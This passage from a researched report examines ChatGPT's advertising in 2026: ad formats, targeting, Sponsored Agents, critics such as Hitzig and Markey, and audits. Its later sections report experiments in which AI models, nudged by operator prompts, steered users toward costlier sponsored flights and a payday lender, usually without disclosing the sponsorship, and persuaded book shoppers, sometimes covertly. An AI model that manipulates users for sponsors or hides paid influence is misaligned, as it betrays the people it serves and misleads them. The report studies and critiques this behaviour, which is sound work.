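OpenAI's clearest written commitment on data was that advertisers would receive only aggregate information, "such as number of views or clicks". Advertisers now also receive totals for purchases and sign-ups, so OpenAI has kept to its wording. The larger change is in the data advertisers can send to OpenAI. In June OpenAI published terms for a tool that lets businesses upload their own customer data, and by August it was offering "custom audiences", which let an advertiser reach particular groups, such as its past customers, as well as people discussing a relevant topic. That is closer to Facebook's advertising than to the Google model that Simo preferred.

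Sensitive topics are harder to judge. In October OpenAI said its guardrails were "helping keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable, sensitive, or otherwise unsuitable contexts", according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). This wording is softer than the flat exclusion of health, mental health and politics during the test, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has dropped the exclusion. The same announcement included a success story from WeightWatchers, which paid 15.3% less to win a customer through ChatGPT than through its usual search ads. A weight-loss company can advertise beside a chat about recipes without breaking a rule on health topics. But someone who asks for low-calorie recipes may be dieting on a doctor's advice or have an eating disorder, and the system has to infer which from the conversation.

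OpenAI is developing pilots with two outside firms, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, to assess whether ads appear in suitable places. The pilots are meant to reassure advertisers about what their brands appear next to, though they may also protect users in distress. OpenAI does not appear to have commissioned a similar outside check on whether advertising affects ChatGPT's answers.

Ads have also moved beyond the bottom of the answer. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), published on 5 October, introduced a visual format that would appear while ChatGPT generates an image, starting with an American test later that month. Schoon (2026) observed in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that this puts ads into the time when users are waiting. It also gives OpenAI a small financial reason to tolerate slow image generation. OpenAI said it would label the ads and keep them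 separate from the image. The new format widens the scope of the ads without breaking a promise, since OpenAI had only planned "to start" at the bottom of answers.

The ads have grown more elaborate. OpenAI has tested larger images with buttons such as "shop now", according to Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT*, and ads that show several advertisers at once, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*. It can also rewrite an advertiser's headline, resize the image, change the link or translate the text, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reported in October. OpenAI's principles don't forbid this, but the label separating ads from answers becomes more important when the company's models write the answer and, increasingly, parts of the ad.

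Sponsored Agents go further than ChatGPT's other ads by letting people who click an ad talk to a chatbot that the business sponsors. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published on 16 September, announced a test of the format. People can ask the chatbot about a product's specifications or uses and then go on to the company's website. The Korean journalist Choi (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and from the user's original chat. In January, Simo had written that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions directly.

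The principle of answer independence covers ChatGPT's own answers, so Sponsored Agents, whose answers are part of an ad, do not break it. But some of the answers people get inside ChatGPT now come from a chatbot with a sponsor. Unlike a static ad, an agent replies in full sentences to whatever the user asks, much as ChatGPT does, and people may forget the ad label after a few messages. They can ask ChatGPT in the original chat whether the agent's claims are true, but this protects them only if ChatGPT's own answers are independent.

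## Whether advertising could change a chatbot's answers: critics and experiments

Critics of ChatGPT's ads worry that advertisers might pay to appear in the answers themselves, that ad revenue might gradually change how OpenAI trains its models and what it optimises them for, and that OpenAI might use what people have confided in ChatGPT to manipulate them into buying things. Experiments published in 2026 show that chatbots can steer shoppers towards sponsored products when their operator tells them to, and that most shoppers don't notice. The experiments don't show that OpenAI tells ChatGPT to do this.

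### Paid content inside answers

On 22 January 2026, six days after OpenAI announced its ad plans, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the heads of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He warned that ads could be "woven directly into the flow of the conversation" and look like any other reply. He asked Altman whether OpenAI intended to put product placements, endorsements or other paid recommendations in ChatGPT's answers, and requested replies from all seven companies by 12 February.

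OpenAI says it labels ads and keeps them apart from answers, which Markey acknowledged as an important safeguard. Outside observations support OpenAI on this point. In an audit published in August, Friedler and colleagues, joined by Ro Encarnación, ran 91 simulated accounts through more than 127,000 conversations. They collected 3,602 ads and found them clearly separated from the model's text, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* places OpenAI's format at the "obvious" end of a range that extends to fully hidden ads.

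Keeping ads separate from answers is a design choice, though, and a company could hide ads in the answers instead. *AdSteer* (2026) presents a method for native advertising, ads written into the generated text, and uses an AI judge to estimate whether users would notice the linked products. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, cite an experiment in which 49% of users failed to detect such ads. As of May 2026, they knew of no publicly documented system that auctioned space inside a chatbot's answers.

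Paid content can also reach an answer without passing through OpenAI's ad system. Chatbots look things up with outside tools, many of which connect through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measured ads that such tools include in the results the model reads. An answer that uses one of these tools could repeat an ad that OpenAI never sold. OpenAI would then find it hard to keep its promise about answers, even if it fully intended to.

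### Hitzig's argument about incentives

Zoë Hitzig spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, where she helped shape how the company built and priced its models. She resigned on 9 February 2026, the day the ad test began, and explained why in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

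Hitzig did not think ads were wrong in themselves, since AI is expensive to run and ads can help pay for wide access. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later ones might not. In the essay, which DT Next reprinted, she wrote that the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules."

Hitzig cited Facebook as a precedent. It promised early on that users would control their data and vote on changes to its policies. It later dropped the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes the company had presented as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig blamed gradual pressure from an advertising model that rewarded engagement. She thought something similar might already have started at OpenAI, citing reports that the company optimised for daily active users,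 probably by making ChatGPT more flattering. This is weaker evidence about advertising than Facebook's history, because a company funded by subscriptions also wants people to come back every day.

The same pressure could affect the model's training. The dfewer blog post *Advertising Will Change AI* describes the advertiser as a "second customer" whose money gradually changes what a developer optimises for. Senator Markey had asked about a cruder version, in which a company pays a developer to train a chatbot more heavily on the company's material. In his letter to Altman, which his office published in full, he asked whether OpenAI had made any agreement that would influence ChatGPT's training, and whether it would commit to making none without clear disclosure.

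OpenAI's best reply on training is Asad Awan's statement in May that ads do not influence the core model. The company also has a commercial reason to avoid bias towards advertisers, since users who noticed it could move to a rival, but this only discourages bias that users can detect.

The record since February fits the first half of Hitzig's prediction better than the second. OpenAI has added ad formats and ways of targeting people. It had reserved the right to "support additional formats, objectives and buying models", as Battelle pointed out at the time. No public evidence shows that it has broken its promise about answers. But Facebook's commitments eroded gradually, so ten months without a known breach is too short to prove her wrong.

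Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, has promised to keep ads out of it altogether. Qiu and Mei summarise the pledge as no sponsored links beside Claude conversations, no advertiser influence on its responses, and no product placements that the user did not ask for. Before the Super Bowl in February, Anthropic ran a campaign with the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. Anthropic gains when people distrust ChatGPT, so the campaign is not evidence about ChatGPT's answers. The pledge also costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Claude has far fewer users and, as Hitzig noted, a completely different revenue strategy. Still, users can check most of the pledge themselves, since they would see a sponsored link if one appeared.

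### What people have confided in ChatGPT

Hitzig also raised the strongest concerns about manipulation. She wrote that ChatGPT's users had created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", partly because they believed they were talking to something with no ulterior agenda. They had told it about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God. She feared that ads built on this archive could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent. An ad system could do this without changing any of ChatGPT's answers if it learned when a person was most likely to give in.

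Markey gave the example of someone who talks to ChatGPT during a crisis and sees no ads. He thought nothing in the January announcement meaningfully prevented OpenAI from using that conversation to choose an ad for them a week later, in a chat about something else.

OpenAI's privacy principle, personalisation controls and limits on ads near sensitive topics respond well to the fear that an advertiser will learn someone's secrets, but less well to Hitzig's worry about what OpenAI itself would do with those secrets.

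The limits on sensitive topics may also be narrower than they sound. In SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a marketing firm's study of 50,006 commercial search terms, ads appeared on 28.69% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. Search Engine Land reported a similar gap for news and politics. Because the firm chose commercial terms, many of the healthcare prompts may have been more like shopping for vitamins than disclosing a diagnosis. Even so, a user who read in January that ads would stay away from health would probably be surprised to learn that they appeared on more than a quarter of these prompts.

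The August audit found that accounts associated with lower median household incomes were more likely to get ads. For every additional $1,000 in income, the odds of getting an ad fell by about 2%, which compounds to roughly 18% for an additional $10,000. The researchers could not tell why, and Communicate stresses that the result does not show deliberate targeting. But if ads did manipulate people, poorer users would be affected more, and they are also the least able to pay for a plan without ads.

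Markey has since introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI already planned to exclude users it identified as under 18 from its ad test, so for ChatGPT the bill would mostly make a company policy a legal requirement.

### Hitzig's alternatives

Hitzig rejected the choice between exploiting free users and shutting them out, and proposed alternatives, including a cross-subsidy. For example, a property website that used AI to write listings it once paid people to write would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. Similarly, American telecoms companies already pay into a fund that keeps phone and broadband service affordable for rural and low-income households.

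She would also accept ads if a body with binding powers oversaw them. It would include independent experts and user representatives, and would decide which conversational data OpenAI could use for targeting, what counted as a material policy change and what users had to be told. She cited Meta's Oversight Board as a partial precedent but noted that critics doubt its effectiveness. Her last suggestion was to put users' data under a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act for them. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, lets members store their health data and decide case by case whether researchers may use it.

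The oversight board and the data trust deal mainly with the use of private conversations. As she described them, neither would have a say in how OpenAI trains its models, so OpenAI could comply with both and still have a biased model. The cross-subsidy would better protect the independence of answers because it reduces the need for ad money. But it is the hardest for one company to adopt alone, since business customers could avoid the surcharge by switching to a competitor. A law covering the whole industry, like the telecoms one, would prevent that.

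*Monetizing Intelligence* models a single dominant platform that sets the quality, ads and price of each of its plans. It finds that advertising can widen access to a useful service, as Simo argued, while leaving other consumers worse off, including subscribers who see no ads.

### How models respond to a hint from their operator

A company can change a chatbot's behaviour without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the instructions the operator gives the model before the user's first message, which users usually cannot see. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, used system prompts to test how 23 models handle a conflict between a user and a sponsor.

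Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking website. The system prompt named some airlines as sponsors and encouraged, but did not order, the model to favour them. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and another that cost little more than half as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6% of the time to poorer users.

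In another test, the user asked to book a specific airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the user and on whether the model reasoned first. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices or flight times in the models' replies. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had been relatively good at recommending the cheaper flight, failed to do so about 98% of the time. GPT-5.1 also recommended a sponsored payday lender in 71% of trials.

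A mild suggestion in the system prompt was enough to bias the models, and their training to be helpful did not reliably override it. Telling them to put the customer first helped to some degree with most models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. The results do not show whether ChatGPT's real system prompt contains such a suggestion, and a booking site's assistant has a more obvious sales role than ChatGPT. The models also differed too much to predict how a newer one would behave.

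*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user asked for a neutral comparison table first. For the two OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53% to zero.

The table itself may have contributed little, because the same request included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. A prompt with that instruction and no table cut the rate to 2.4%. The defence only helps people who suspect a problem, and it relies on the model having a fair list to work from. In this experiment, the model was given both flights. If a biased search system had already removed the cheaper one, the table would have omitted it and still looked neutral.

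The exact percentages also depend on the grader. An AI model classified each reply, and when Maier and colleagues changed the grader, the sponsored rate for the same replies ranged from 47% to 71%. The effect of the users' requests appeared with every grader.

### What shoppers notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how people react by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue and giving them the book after the study. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models.

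| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, with sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with the model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same persuasion, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with the model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

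The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

When the chatbot described the books neutrally, the share of people who chose a sponsored book did not differ significantly between chat and search. When it actively persuaded them, that share was nearly triple the share in search. Labels and a warning lowered it by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, so labels may help somewhat but fell far short of cancelling the effect of persuasion. Hidden persuasion was less effective, but it still led far more people to choose sponsored books than placement did.

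This is fairly reassuring about ChatGPT's standard ads. Putting a sponsored book at the top of the chatbot's list had little effect, and a labelled ad below an independent answer is less intrusive than that. Sponsored Agents are closer to the labelled persuasion, though their users have clicked on a company's ad and know whose product it is. Choosing a free book is also a low-stakes decision, and people may be harder to sway when choosing a laptop or a loan.

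The experiment also supports the doubt about OpenAI's trust metrics. People who used the chatbots, including those the chatbot had steered, rated their experience more highly than people who used search. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 in place of their book, those who had faced persuasion kept the book about as often as everyone else. Some of them changed their minds only after the researchers revealed the sponsorship, and the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points.

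### What a direct test would need

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the change in a model's output, in favour of some commercial interest, from what it would have produced with no intervention. For a product x, a user u and a conversation c, they write it as:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

The first term is the probability that product x is recommended or chosen when a commercial intervention π is in place. The second is the same probability with no intervention. The "do" means that someone sets the condition deliberately, as in an experiment, rather than observing cases where it happens to hold. If ChatGPT recommended a brand of boots in 12% of answers with the intervention and 10% without it, the influence would be two percentage points.

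The available data on ChatGPT don't show how often it would have mentioned advertisers' brands without the ads. In SE Ranking's study, ChatGPT cited 3.63% of advertisers as a source in the answer above their ad and mentioned 4.44% of their brands, according to Search Engine Land, which concluded that buying an ad does not seem to make a brand much more likely to feature in the answer. The figures rule out a scheme that put most advertisers into the answers. But if ChatGPT would have mentioned 3% of those brands anyway, ads would have raised their mentions by almost half, and if it would have mentioned 4.44%, ads would have had no effect.

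Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. Halliday (2026) reports in *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search* that ChatGPT's citations on queries about brands fell by 41% around the launch of ads and recovered by March. The ads kept running while citations recovered, so something else, such as a change to the model or its search system, could easily explain both the fall and the recovery.

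Nobody appears to have published an audit that compares ChatGPT's answers with and without ads. Outsiders could run a useful one with the help of a few advertisers. Each advertiser would switch its campaign on and off in randomly chosen weeks, while researchers asked ChatGPT the same questions from fresh accounts and counted how often it recommended the brand. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of answers recommending the brand, they would need about 3,800 independent answers with the campaign on and as many with it off, which a team that can collect 50,000 could easily gather.

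Such an audit could detect ChatGPT favouring companies while they were paying, but it would miss the slow pressure Hitzig described, because a model that had learned to favour big advertisers in general would do so in both sets of weeks. Counting brand names would also miss subtler framing. Qiu and Mei give the example of an answer about fatigue that suggests vitamin deficiencies instead of lifestyle changes, which would help supplement makers without naming any of them.

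To measure those effects, researchers would need to compare ChatGPT with a version trained without any feedback from the advertising business, which only OpenAI could supply. OpenAI could more easily let an independent auditor check whether the measures it uses to choose between versions of the model include ad clicks or revenue.
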